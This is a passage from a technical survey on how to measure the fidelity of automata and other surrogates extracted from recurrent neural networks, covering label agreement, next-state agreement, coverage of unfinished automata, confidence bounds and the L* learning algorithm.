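These results support Zhou's view of what to optimise, but Zhou goes too far in also proposing to drop accuracy from the evaluation when the aim is to understand the network. Without the accuracies of both the network and the surrogate, a reader can't tell whether 98% fidelity means that the surrogate repeats all of the network's errors or none of them. Fidelity is also useful when the aim is accuracy, because correct labels are often scarce, whereas the network can label any number of inputs. If the network's accuracy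 a is known, the surrogate's accuracy on the same input distribution is at least a + f − 1, where f is the fidelity, and f can be estimated without correct labels.

### Extraction for accuracy and for fidelity in 2026

In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract transducers from recurrent networks with accuracy as their only aim. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that writes an output string as it reads its input. One of their tasks is to turn a verb and a set of grammatical tags into the right form, such as "run" into "runs". An expert can take about forty hours to write such a transducer by hand. Ginn and colleagues instead train a recurrent network on the task, cluster its hidden states, and use the clusters as the transducer's states.

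Ginn and colleagues measure success only by how often the transducer's output exactly matches the correct string on held-out data. They do not report how often it agrees with the network. On this word-form task, their transducers beat two versions of a classical learning algorithm in 21 of 22 languages and equalled the hand-written transducers in two. During extraction, they also use the correct outputs for strings in the training set and discard the network's predictions, relying on the network's outputs only for the extra strings they generate. TREPAN instead replaces the training labels with the network's predictions. Both choices make sense given their aims, but a high score for one of Ginn and colleagues' transducers is not evidence about how its network behaves.

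In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) aimed for fidelity to the model rather than accuracy on real outcomes. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. The language model GPT-6 Astra could only query each model for predictions, and it had to write a formula that reproduced them and list the model's problems. Liu and Yang scored the formulas only against the audited model's predictions. Scoring them against patients' real outcomes would have favored formulas that left out the flaws the audit was meant to find. On average, the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the predictions, and GPT-6 Astra identified the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the task found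 all 24 flaws.

Liu and Yang also tested whether patterns in the models held for patients. GPT-6 Astra flagged 601 relationships in the eight unaltered models as unexpected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables.

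## How is label agreement measured for automata extracted from recurrent networks?

An automaton extracted from a recurrent network has to track the network's state through a whole string, and it may have no transition for the next symbol, whereas a decision tree labels every input it receives. The automaton's fidelity therefore depends on how the extraction grouped the network's hidden vectors and on how the researcher treats strings that the automaton can't finish.

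### From hidden vectors to states

Most extraction methods use quantisation. In their verification paper, Wang and colleagues follow a typical procedure:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Divide the recorded vectors into groups, each of which becomes a state.
3. For each group and symbol, count how often the network moves to each group.
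4. Keep the frequent moves and discard the rare ones.
5. Reduce the result to its smallest equivalent automaton with a standard minimisation algorithm.

The second step has two common versions. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut each dimension of the hidden space into q equal intervals. For a hidden state of N numbers, this creates q^N regions, so eight numbers and two intervals give 256. The other version is k-means clustering, which places K centres among the recorded vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. The researcher chooses K, so the number of groups doesn't grow with the size of the hidden state.

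A toy example shows how the grouping affects fidelity. Suppose a network has learned the parity language perfectly, accepting exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s, and its hidden state is a single number between 0 and 1. The hidden state is 0.1 when the count of 1s is even. When the count is odd, the hidden state is 0.4 if the last symbol was a 1 and 0.9 if it was a 0.

With two equal intervals, 0.1 and 0.4 both fall in the lower region. On the eight strings of length three, the network makes 24 moves:

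| From region | Symbol | Moves to lower region | Moves to upper region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Lower | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Upper | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the same symbol, the network stayed in the lower region eight times and moved from it to the upper region three times, so the extraction discards the three moves. The automaton therefore never leaves its start state. The network rejects on most of the vectors in the lower region, so the automaton rejects every string, and its fidelity is 50%.

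Three equal intervals put 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 in separate regions. The moves no longer conflict, and minimisation merges the regions of 0.4 and 0.9 because both accept and have the same successors. This gives the correct two-state automaton and 100% fidelity.

K-means would also need three clusters here, since with two it would group 0.4 with 0.1. K-means groups vectors that are close together, but an automaton needs groups of vectors that behave alike. Jacobsson makes the same criticism of general-purpose clustering for extraction.

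### What the early papers reported

In a review, Jacobsson traces the equal-interval method to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991. They explored the network by breadth-first search. Starting from the initial hidden vector, they tried every symbol, noted which regions the network reached, and continued from each new region until no more appeared. They explored only the first vector they found in each region, so no region could have two different transitions for the same symbol. If the search finished, every region they had found also had a transition for every symbol.

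Watrous and Kuhn (1992) recorded hidden vectors while the network read its usual data. This avoids states that realistic strings never reach, but the resulting automaton can have conflicting or missing transitions. Schellhammer and colleagues (1998) resolved conflicts by dropping the rarer transitions and replaced missing ones with transitions to a "rescue state". Jacobsson counted eight methods in the literature for dividing the hidden space and found no study that compared them.

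Early researchers usually cared more about accuracy than fidelity, and this influenced how they chose the number of intervals, q. Giles and colleagues suggested starting with q = 2 and raising it until the automaton classified the whole training set correctly. The choice of q matters because, as Omlin and Giles point out, their algorithm can extract different automata from the same network. When the network misclassifies a training string, choosing q by the true labels favours an automaton that classifies the string correctly over one that reproduces the network's error.

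Several of these papers reported that the automaton generalised better than its network. *An empirical evaluation of rule extraction from recurrent neural networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found this in some cases. That is good for someone who wants to learn the language, but it also means the automaton's fidelity is below 100%.

Omlin, Giles and Miller (1992) checked another kind of agreement. They extracted automata from one network with finer and finer intervals and tested whether the minimised automata were all equivalent. They took equivalence as a sign that the network had generalised well, without needing a test set. However, this check compares the automata only with one another, and they could all differ from the network in the same way.

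Kolen (1993) objected to extraction altogether, calling it "fool's gold". A network's hidden state varies continuously, and Kolen showed that different ways of discretizing such a system can produce fundamentally different kinds of machine. Jacobsson accepts this but replies that the useful question is how well a finite automaton approximates the network, and answering that requires a measure of fidelity.

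Jacobsson designed an extractor to maximise fidelity, and compares an extractor that seeks accuracy to a medical instrument that describes how a sick patient would be if healthy. Jacobsson's extractor starts with a coarse division of the hidden space and uses the current automaton's failed predictions to refine it.

### 130 extractions per network

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, success rate and fidelity. For T extractions, their success rate is

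success rate = (number of extracted automata with 100% test accuracy) / T

They describe this as the rate of recovering the correct automaton, but the formula also counts an automaton as a success if its only mistakes are on strings outside the test set.

Wang and colleagues' main experiment used second-order networks, which compute each new hidden value from products of the old hidden values and the input values. In effect, each symbol has its own set of weights for updating the hidden state, much as each symbol has its own column in an automaton's transition table. For each Tomita language, they extracted 130 automata from a trained network, using ten random starting values for the hidden state at each K from 3 to 15.

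The success rate was 100% for language 1 and 50% for language 3, and it averaged 75% over the seven languages. The networks had perfect test accuracy, so the errors arose during extraction. The starting value heavily affected the result when K was small but hardly mattered when K was large.

The smallest automaton for language 3 has five states, or four without the dead state, so three clusters can't reproduce it. This made at least 10 of the 65 failures on this language inevitable. Starting K at a higher value would probably have given a better success rate with the same networks.

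Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four other types of network of about the same size. Elman networks, the simplest, add the contributions of the hidden state and the input, while MI-RNNs multiply them. GRUs and LSTMs have gates that control what they keep in memory. On languages 5 and 6, only the second-order networks and MI-RNNs ever yielded a correct automaton.

The paper relates this to how many edits it takes to turn an accepted string into a rejected one, or the reverse. In languages 5 and 6, a single edit was always enough at the lengths calculated, whereas in languages 1, 2 and 7 the average number of edits grows with length. For Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs, the extracted automata were less accurate on languages where fewer edits were needed.

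Training time also affects how often extraction is stable. In *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) extracted automata from networks trained on the Tomita languages. Eight out of ten extractions were stable for second-order networks, six for LSTMs and five for simple recurrent networks. When they stopped training after the network had scored 100% on validation strings for five rounds in a row, the number fell to four for LSTMs and three for simple recurrent networks. Equally accurate networks can therefore differ in how easily an automaton can be extracted from them.

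### Four flipped labels

To get a more informative fidelity score than the trivial 1 of two perfect models, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of four training strings, two that the language accepts and two that it rejects. They trained each type of network on the altered data and extracted one automaton from it with K = 20. They reported fidelity for three of the languages:

| Network | Language 3 | Language 4 | Language 7 |
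|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Elman | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| MI-RNN | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GRU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the networks tolerate noise well but that MI-RNNs are more sensitive to it. They say noise made the MI-RNN a worse classifier, which led to a worse automaton. But in their results, every network, including the MI-RNN, was at least 99% accurate on both the noisy and the clean data.

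Fidelity and the surrogate's accuracy can differ by no more than the network's error rate. The network was almost perfect, so if the scores come from the same strings, the automaton with 0.40 fidelity was only about 40% accurate. The extraction failed, since an automaton that gave every string the more common of the network's two labels would have had a fidelity of at least 0.50.

The noise may have contributed by spreading out the hidden vectors so that the clusters mixed vectors with different behaviour. The experiment can't show this, because it includes no fidelity score for an MI-RNN trained on clean labels. Each score also comes from a single extraction. In the main experiment, half the extractions for language 3 failed even with a perfect second-order network, so one low score could be due to chance. MI-RNNs generally ranked second in that experiment.

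Flipping four labels also did little to separate fidelity from accuracy, because the networks still misclassified at most about 1% of strings. A better test would flip enough labels, or choose them systematically enough, for the network to learn a wrong rule. Fidelity would then show whether the automaton reproduced that rule.

Wang and colleagues also varied K from 6 to 30 for the MI-RNN, and the automata's accuracy on clean data and their fidelity both rose with K. The same happened in the toy parity case, where a finer division separated vectors that needed different successors. The 0.40 is therefore a score for one network at one setting, and 20 clusters was already four times the number of states the language's automaton needs.

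Because K has such a large effect, a researcher who tries many values and reports the best test score will overstate fidelity. Choosing K on one set of strings and measuring fidelity on another avoids this.

### Strings the automaton can't finish

A finer division does not always help. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied Omlin and Giles's method to larger, more modern networks. The original demonstration used eight hidden values, which gave 256 regions at q = 2. Weiss and colleagues put the number at 2^50, or about a million billion, for their smallest network.

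The search did not finish within its 1,000-second limit. The partial automata it produced often had over 60,000 states, although the languages needed ten at most. A partial automaton *covers* a string if it has an arrow to follow for every symbol in the string. These automata often agreed with the network on more than 99% of the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

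Weiss and colleagues suggest that there were so many regions that each hidden vector may have fallen in its own region. In that case, the automaton is just a tree of the strings the search has already tried, and it agrees with the network on those strings because each state stores the network's label for one of them. The size of the automata fits this explanation. Over a three-letter alphabet there are 29,524 strings of up to nine letters and 88,573 of up to ten, so a tree with 60,000 states would end partway through the strings of length ten.

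The paper's supplement gives coverage and agreement by length for shorter, 50-second runs. The table below uses the results for three GRUs with 50 hidden units, trained on five-state languages over three letters. Their partial automata had about 4,500 states each. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| String length | Coverage | Agreement on covered strings | Fidelity if all uncovered strings count as disagreements | Fidelity if all uncovered strings count as agreements |
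|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.73% | 90.52% | 45.9% | 95.2% |
| 15 | 25.26% | 91.95% | 23.2% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 2.66% | 96.25% | 2.6% | 99.9% |

If c is the coverage and g the agreement on covered strings, the lower score is c × g and the upper score is c × g + (1 − c). Between lengths 10 and 50, agreement on covered strings rises while the lower score falls from 46% to under 3%. The 96.25% figure also comes from very few strings. If Weiss and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 strings per length, as they did for their own method, the figure means 77 agreements out of 80 covered strings.

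Counting uncovered strings as disagreements follows the definition of fidelity most closely, since an automaton that gives no label can't match the network's. Another common convention treats a missing arrow as a rejection. This is harmless if the automaton has only left out its dead state, but in an unfinished automaton it counts every uncovered string that the network rejects as an agreement. At length 50, the score becomes 51% if the network rejects half of the uncovered strings and approaches 100% if it rejects nearly all of them, even though the automaton has followed almost none of the strings to the end. If a paper reports coverage and agreement separately, readers can apply whichever convention they prefer.

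Slimi and colleagues use the rejection convention for their lattice automata, which read sequences of real numbers. Each arrow is labeled with an interval instead of a single symbol. The automaton accepts a sequence only if it can follow matching arrows to an accepting state, so it rejects a sequence when no arrow matches the next number.

Slimi and colleagues divide the disagreements into sequences that only the automaton accepts and sequences that only the network accepts. In the workshop version of their paper, fidelity on a real-number variant of Tomita language 2 was 62.75%. The automaton alone accepted 0.06% of sequences, and the network alone accepted 37.19%. The three figures add up to 100%, which confirms that the fidelity score is the percentage of sequences on which the automaton and the network agree.

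Slimi and colleagues note that errors of the second kind can arise when the researcher builds the automaton from too few sequences. In this case, however, the cause was errors in their implementation, which they found later. The corrected paper replaces these results with 100% throughout. A low fidelity score can thus reflect a fault in the extraction software, as well as a limitation of the method or an unusual network.

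### Comparing published scores

The fidelity of an automaton to a given network can change greatly with the balance of accepted and rejected strings in the test set. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it scored 100% on a test set of 2,000 strings, half of them valid. They then used k-means extraction with up to 100 clusters and got an automaton that rejects every string. Its fidelity is 50% on that test set, but would probably be close to 100% on random strings of the 38 permitted characters, because valid addresses are extremely rare among them.

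The balance of accepted and rejected strings also differs between languages within a single study. Weiss and colleagues tried to include equal numbers of each in their training sets, but for Tomita language 1 they could find only 14 accepted strings for a set of 613. An automaton that rejects everything would agree with their network on 97.7% of that set, but on only 52.4% of the training set for language 6. A fidelity of 97% would therefore be slightly worse than rejecting everything for language 1, but much better for language 6.

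Fidelity can also depend on string length. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their networks on short strings, then looked for errors at length 200. They started with strings that both the network and the correct automaton accepted, and checked every neighbour, meaning every string that differs by one symbol change, insertion or deletion. For an Elman network trained on language 3, about 96% of the strings had a neighbour that the correct automaton accepts and the network rejects. They found no such neighbours for the second-order network or the MI-RNN. The Elman network's fidelity of 1.00 on language 3 in the flipped-label experiment therefore applies to short strings, and the correct automaton could be a poor surrogate for such a network on longer ones.

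Comparing two extraction methods requires applying both to the same trained networks and scoring them on the same strings. Such comparisons were rare in the early literature, and Jacobsson found only one, by Vahed and Omlin. They ignored the hidden states and learned an automaton from the network's outputs for every string up to a certain length. Their method recovered the correct automaton more often than clustering did, but they tested it on only one randomly generated ten-state language. Also, recovering the correct automaton is evidence of fidelity only if the network had learned that language.

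## Does agreement on the next state show more than agreement on the label?

A surrogate can match the network's labels while going through different states. Next-state agreement compares the states after each symbol, so it can show more than label agreement. But it is also easier to inflate, because the researcher chooses what counts as a state.

### Scoring a single step

The score needs a function c that assigns every hidden vector to an automaton state, for example the cluster it falls in. To score one step, the researcher:

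1. finds the state c(h_{t−1}) of the network's current hidden vector;
2. looks up the automaton's transition δ from that state on the next symbol, x_t;
3. runs the network on the same symbol and checks whether c(h_t), the state of the new hidden vector, is the one the automaton predicted.

next-state agreement = (number of steps with δ(c(h_{t−1}), x_t) = c(h_t)) / (number of steps)

Suppose a clustering produces two states, and the network makes 400 moves between them:

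| Current state | Symbol | Moves to state 1 | Moves to state 2 | Commonest successor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 90 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | a | 60 | 40 | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 100 | 2 | 100 |

An automaton that always takes the most common successor predicts 350 of the 400 moves correctly, or 87.5%. No other DFA with these two states does better. But this automaton goes to state 1 after every a and to state 2 after every b, so its state depends only on the last symbol. If the network's 40 moves from state 2 back to state 2 on an a reflect a longer memory, the automaton captures none of it.

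Merging the two states raises next-state agreement to 100%, because there is only one state to move to. The merged automaton gives every string the same label, so it explains nothing. Suppose the network accepts at every vector in state 1 and rejects at every vector in state 2. The merged automaton then matches the network's label after at most 250 of the 400 steps (62.5%), compared with 350 for the two-state automaton. Next-state agreement therefore means little unless the researcher also reports label agreement and the number of states.

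### Five hundred regular languages

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a score of this kind on about 500 networks, each trained on a different randomly generated regular language (one that some finite automaton recognises). For each language, they took the smallest correct DFA, which had up to 14 states, and trained a classifier, the *decoder*, to infer the DFA's current state from the network's hidden vector. The decoder serves as c. They did not extract automata, so their scores relate the network to the ground truth, but the same formulas measure fidelity if an extracted automaton replaces the correct DFA.

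Let D be the set of test strings, |w| the length of a string w, and q_t the state that the DFA reaches by itself after t symbols. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Before any merging of states, the two scores are:

decoding accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ_w (1/|w|) Σ_t 1[c(h_t) = q_t]

transitional accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ_w (1/|w|) Σ_t 1[c(h_t) = δ(c(h_{t−1}), x_t)]

Transitional accuracy starts the DFA at every step from the state decoded from the network, while decoding accuracy lets the DFA read the whole string without resetting its state. Both scores average over the steps in each string and then across strings, so a step in a short string counts for more. For example, if a one-symbol string has its only step wrong and a nine-symbol string has every step right, the score is 50%, although nine of the ten steps are right.

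Decoding accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the DFAs grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues then merged DFA states one pair at a time, each time choosing the pair that gave the highest decoding accuracy. A few merges were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy. In a DFA for simple email addresses, the first merges joined states that read the same kind of letter sequence in different parts of the address. Michalenko and colleagues conclude that the networks represent a coarser version of the correct DFA.

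Merging automatically raises decoding accuracy, as they acknowledge, so they compared their merges with random ones, which raised it less. Transitional accuracy has the same weakness. Their formula applies the DFA's transition to the unmerged state and then merges the result, so with a fixed decoder, merging can never lower the score. Merging can lower the score of an automaton that has to run on merged states, because when two states with different successors become one, the automaton can keep only one of the successors.

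No two states in a minimal DFA are interchangeable, because some continuation leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. A network that labels every string correctly must therefore distinguish them in some way. If a decoder can't separate them, either the network mislabels some strings or the decoder has missed the difference. Checking the network's labels on continuations that distinguish the two states would help show which.

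### One step or the whole string

Transitional accuracy measures *one-step agreement*, which resets the surrogate to the network's state before every symbol. Decoding accuracy measures *free-running agreement*, which starts both models at the beginning of the string and lets the surrogate continue from its own predictions. Using an automaton in place of the network requires free-running agreement, because there will be no hidden vectors to reset it with.

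If one-step agreement is perfect on a string and both models start in the same state, free-running agreement is perfect too. The first prediction is right, so the second starts from the right state, and so on. If all the vectors in each state also have the same label, and the automaton uses that label, the two models must agree on the string's label.

Below 100%, the two scores can differ widely. With 99% one-step agreement and independent errors, the chance of 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But errors need not be independent. On strings of length 100, an error rate of 1% means an average of one error per string. The share of error-free runs is then 99% if 1% of the strings contain all the errors, but zero if every string contains exactly one. In general, when the error rate is e and all strings have n steps, at least 1 − ne of the runs are error-free. For an error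 rate of 1%, this guarantees that at least half the runs are error-free at 50 steps, but it gives no guarantee at 100.

A surrogate can still finish in the right state after an error, depending on its transitions. After one error, the parity automaton's state differs from the network's until a second error cancels the first. If every 100-symbol string has its single error on the first symbol, one-step agreement is 99% and free-running agreement is 0%. With independent errors at a rate of e per step, the chance that the automaton is in the right state after n steps is (1 + (1 − 2e)^n)/2. After 100 steps with a 1% error rate, that is about 57%, not much better than guessing.

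The two-state automaton in the table recovers from errors immediately. Suppose it is in state 1 while the network is in state 2. If the next symbol is b, both go to state 2 and the earlier error no longer matters. The automaton's next state depends only on the symbol it reads, so its free-running agreement is also 87.5%.

Many automata fall between these extremes. Suppose that half the symbols a two-state automaton reads send both states to the same successor, and the other half send them to different successors, as every symbol does in the parity automaton. If one-step agreement is 99% and errors are independent, free-running agreement settles at about 98%, however long the strings are.

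### Surrogates that follow the network's states

Some surrogates achieve high label agreement without reading the input. Dong, Zhang and colleagues extract a probabilistic automaton, which has a probability on each transition, in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019). They cluster the network's hidden vectors with k-means and rewrite each training string as the sequence of clusters the network passes through, followed by the string's label. They then arrange these sequences in a tree and merge nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar continuations.

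The method classifies a new text by running the network on it, following the resulting cluster sequence through the automaton, and choosing the label that the automaton is most likely to reach from there. On one film review, the network passed through cluster 1 three times and then cluster 0 six times, and the automaton gave "positive" a probability of about 85%.

Dong and colleagues measure fidelity as label agreement, but the network supplies the cluster at every step, including the last. The score therefore measures neither free-running agreement nor next-state agreement, since it never compares a predicted state with the network's next state. They say they intend the automaton for interpretation rather than for making predictions on its own.

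The probabilistic automaton's reported fidelity is 89% on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 96% on reviews from IMDB. A DFA built from the most frequent moves between clusters reached 64% and 62%. If that DFA processed the words on its own, part of the gap reflects the help that the probabilistic automaton gets from the network. A useful control would ignore the automaton and give each text the label that the network most often gives to texts ending in the same cluster. Any improvement on that control would come from the automaton.

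Dong and colleagues also compared their method with that of Weiss and colleagues, whose DFAs read the input symbols directly and have no access to the network's states. On the Tomita languages and a balanced-parentheses task, those DFAs still had fidelity 3.4 points higher on average. On the film reviews, Weiss and colleagues' method ran out of time because it had to treat every word as a separate symbol, and the Rotten Tomatoes vocabulary alone had about 21,000 words.

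One of the highest scores for the probabilistic automata was 99.3%, for an LSTM trained on Tomita language 5, but the LSTM's own accuracy was only 74.5%. The language has no strings of odd length, and half of the test lengths were odd, so a model that rejects every string would be right on about 75% of random strings spread evenly over those lengths. If the LSTM rejected nearly every string, an automaton could easily match it by doing the same.

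The number of clusters is also a poor guide to the size of these automata, because one cluster can produce several states with different histories. For the IMDB reviews, two clusters led to five states and ten clusters led to 1,505, which makes the larger automaton hardly readable.

*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for debugging recurrent networks that classify text. The tool compresses each hidden vector to 20 numbers, groups the results into 40 states, and draws the network's moves between them as a diagram. The paper's "prediction consistency" is label agreement, which on test data was 99.9% for detecting toxic comments, 97.0% for detecting insincere questions on Quora, and 85.6% for sorting news articles into four topics.

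The published algorithm returns the compression and the clustering but no transition function. The abstracted model therefore presumably takes its states from the network's hidden vectors, as Dong and colleagues' automaton does. If so, the scores show that vectors in the same state usually lead to the same label, but not that the model's transitions predict the next state. The toxicity score also needs a baseline, because 92% of the training comments belonged to one class.

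These gaps matter less for a debugging tool, because its users still have the network. In a study with 28 participants, those using DeepSeer identified the causes of wrong predictions more accurately than those using LIME, a popular tool that scores the importance of each word.

### Merging vectors that coincide

When van Rossem and Saxe extracted automata from their parity network, they merged two hidden vectors into one state only if they were less than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation apart. If two vectors are exactly equal, the network maps them to equal vectors on the same symbol and produces equal outputs from then on. Merging them therefore guarantees perfect next-state agreement for every possible continuation, including those outside the test set.

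A cutoff above zero weakens this guarantee, because a small difference can grow over later steps. However, van Rossem and Saxe found that all 103,460 pairs of strings whose vectors merged had the same correct outputs on every possible continuation. This check used the task's correct outputs rather than the network's own, but the trained network also answered correctly on very long strings. The average distance between hidden vectors grew throughout training, so the vectors did not merge because the whole space was shrinking.

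The final automaton had far more than the two states that parity requires, because many strings with the same parity kept separate hidden vectors. Minimisation reduced it to two states. Both versions give the same labels, and both can have perfect next-state agreement if the researcher assigns vectors to each automaton's states appropriately. Only the larger automaton preserves differences between hidden vectors that don't affect the output. Perfect scores on both labels and next states therefore don't determine which automaton describes the network better.

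### Are the states in the network or in the method?

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued against extraction partly from the definition of a state in automata theory, where two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Hidden vectors that are close together can fail this test because they may later move apart.

To demonstrate this, Kolen started a three-unit network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The network output A or B depending on the sign of its first unit. All 1,000 copies gave the same output for six steps. Their outputs began to differ at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the copies had spread over the whole region that the network visits. Kolen concludes that extraction methods based only on single transitions can't solve the problem.

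Dividing the space more finely may not solve it either. One of Kolen's examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and drops any whole-number part, with output A, B or C depending on which third of the range it is in. Whether the range is divided into 3, 30 or 3,000 equal intervals, doubling stretches each interval over exactly two others of the same division, possibly including itself. If the numbers are evenly spread, the best possible next-state agreement is therefore 50% in all three cases. Yet every interval has a single output, so a surrogate that takes its current interval from the system always gives the right label. Next-state agreement reveals a failure here that label agreement would miss.

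Kolen's other argument uses a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer repeatedly records whether the dot is to the left or the right of a line, which gives runs of r followed by runs of l of nearly equal length. The patterns from wheels of many speeds together form a language that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language belongs to an even more complex class, although the wheels move as before. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what type of machine a system "really" is. It is a weaker objection to measuring how well an automaton fits one network, because the complexity comes from pooling many wheels, and a single wheel produces at most three of these patterns.

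Van Rossem and Saxe had a similar problem when they counted states in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A much larger or smaller cutoff gave either one state or the maximum possible number.

Kolen accepts that the network's internal behaviour may not matter to someone who only wants an automaton and will discard the network. The objection therefore applies mainly when the aim of extraction is to understand the network, which is when Zhou recommends fidelity.

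One reply is that some networks do have finitely many states. *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) analyses what a recurrent network must be like if it behaves as a finite automaton. According to the summary in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a network that does this robustly must organise its hidden space into separate closed regions, each with a nonempty interior. In such a network, the regions already exist before the researcher looks for them.

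Noise is another reason to describe recurrent networks as finite automata. Maass and Orponen (1996), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that even arbitrarily small noise reduces the power of analog systems, including neural networks, to that of finite automata. Casey had reached a similar conclusion for recurrent networks, but acknowledged in *Correction to Proof* that the original proof was technically incorrect. These results limit what noisy networks can compute, but they don't show that a clustering algorithm has found the right regions in a particular network.

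Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) tested this in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* by adding noise to small networks during training. In a network trained on Tomita language 3, the hidden vectors formed eight compact clusters without imposed quantisation. On any given symbol, all the vectors in a cluster moved to the same next cluster, and minimisation gave the correct five-state DFA. Disturbed vectors returned to the expected clusters within a few steps, the opposite of what happened in Kolen's network.

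The noise-trained networks also stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols, though they were trained on strings of at most 100. A standard LSTM began to fail on language 3 after about 300,000 symbols. But Oliva and Lago-Fernández used noise because it pushes hidden units towards a few fixed values, so their results show that a network can have stable, discrete states, not that networks trained in the ordinary way usually do.

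Another reply is to change how the extraction divides the space of hidden vectors. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici divide it by how the network behaves rather than by the distance between vectors. This is closer to the definition of a state that Kolen starts from, but that definition covers all possible future inputs, and an extractor can observe the network on only finitely many.

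## What does a high agreement rate on sampled inputs prove?

A finite test can support a conclusion about untested strings if the researcher finalizes the surrogate before drawing the test strings and draws them independently from a distribution they can specify. For example, they could pick a length from 1 to 20 at random and then toss a coin for each symbol. Under these conditions, each test string reveals a disagreement with probability p, the disagreement rate under that distribution, and the task is to infer p from the test results.

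### Bounds on the disagreement rate

*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (Chen, Lii and colleagues, 2015) explains the reasoning with a shipment of goods that is too large to inspect in full. An inspector picks n items at random, finds no defects, and reports that at most a fraction ε of the shipment is defective. If the true fraction is higher than ε, the chance of picking n good items is below (1 − ε)^n. The inspector can make this bound as small as they like by picking more items.

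For an automaton, the defects are disagreements with the network. The chance that n strings all agree is (1 − p)^n. A researcher who accepts a risk δ of being wrong can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than δ. With confidence 1 − δ, that leaves

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

If n sampled strings produce no disagreement, the 95% upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is about 3/n, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. For 600 strings, the bound is about 0.5%. Whatever the true rate, a random sample has at most a 5% chance of giving a bound that is too low, so the 95% describes the method rather than the particular automaton.

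If k of the n strings produce a disagreement, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

An exact binomial interval takes more computation but is tighter. Its upper limit is the largest p at which k or fewer disagreements have probability at least δ. The table compares the two for 600 samples at 95% confidence.

| Disagreements in 600 samples | Observed agreement | Guaranteed agreement (Hoeffding) | Guaranteed agreement (exact) |
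|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 99% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 95% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| 60 | 90% | 85.0% | 87.7% |

Hoeffding's inequality therefore guarantees at least 90% agreement with up to 30 disagreements, while the exact interval still guarantees it with 47. Hoeffding's margin is always five points here because it allows for the most variable case, in which the two models disagree on half of all inputs. When they rarely disagree, the score varies much less from sample to sample, so the exact interval is narrower. But Hoeffding's inequality applies to any score between 0 and 1, including next-state agreement averaged over each string.

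Researchers can easily overcount samples. Suppose a researcher draws 60 strings of length ten and compares the two models' labels after every symbol. That makes 600 comparisons but only 60 independent draws, since the ten comparisons within a string involve overlapping inputs. If all 600 agree, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 4.9% of strings contain any disagreement.

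Chen and colleagues had this problem when they learned automata that describe the possible paths through a computer program. Their testing tool explored paths in batches, choosing each path based on earlier ones. They restarted the tool after every batch and counted each batch as one sample, so their guarantee limits the share of batches that contain an error, not the share of paths.

### How L* learns an automaton

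These bounds apply to a finished surrogate, but a researcher can also build the test into the extraction. The usual method is L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether a given string is in the language. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed automaton classifies every string correctly, and the teacher answers "yes" or gives a counterexample.

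L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table. Each row stands for a string that the automaton might have read so far, each column for a possible continuation, and each entry records whether the two together are in the language. Strings with identical rows share a state. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, works through an example that is Tomita's second language written with letters, so that the correct strings consist of ab repeated any number of times:

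1. L* asks about the empty string, a and b. Only the empty string is in the language, so a and b share a row.
2. L* asks about aa and ab, and finds that reading b after a leads back to acceptance. It proposes an automaton with two states.
3. This automaton treats b like a, so it wrongly accepts bb. The teacher returns bb as a counterexample.
4. L* compares a with b again. Adding a b to each gives ab, which is in the language, and bb, which is not. The two strings therefore need different states.
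5. L* proposes a three-state automaton, and the teacher answers "yes".

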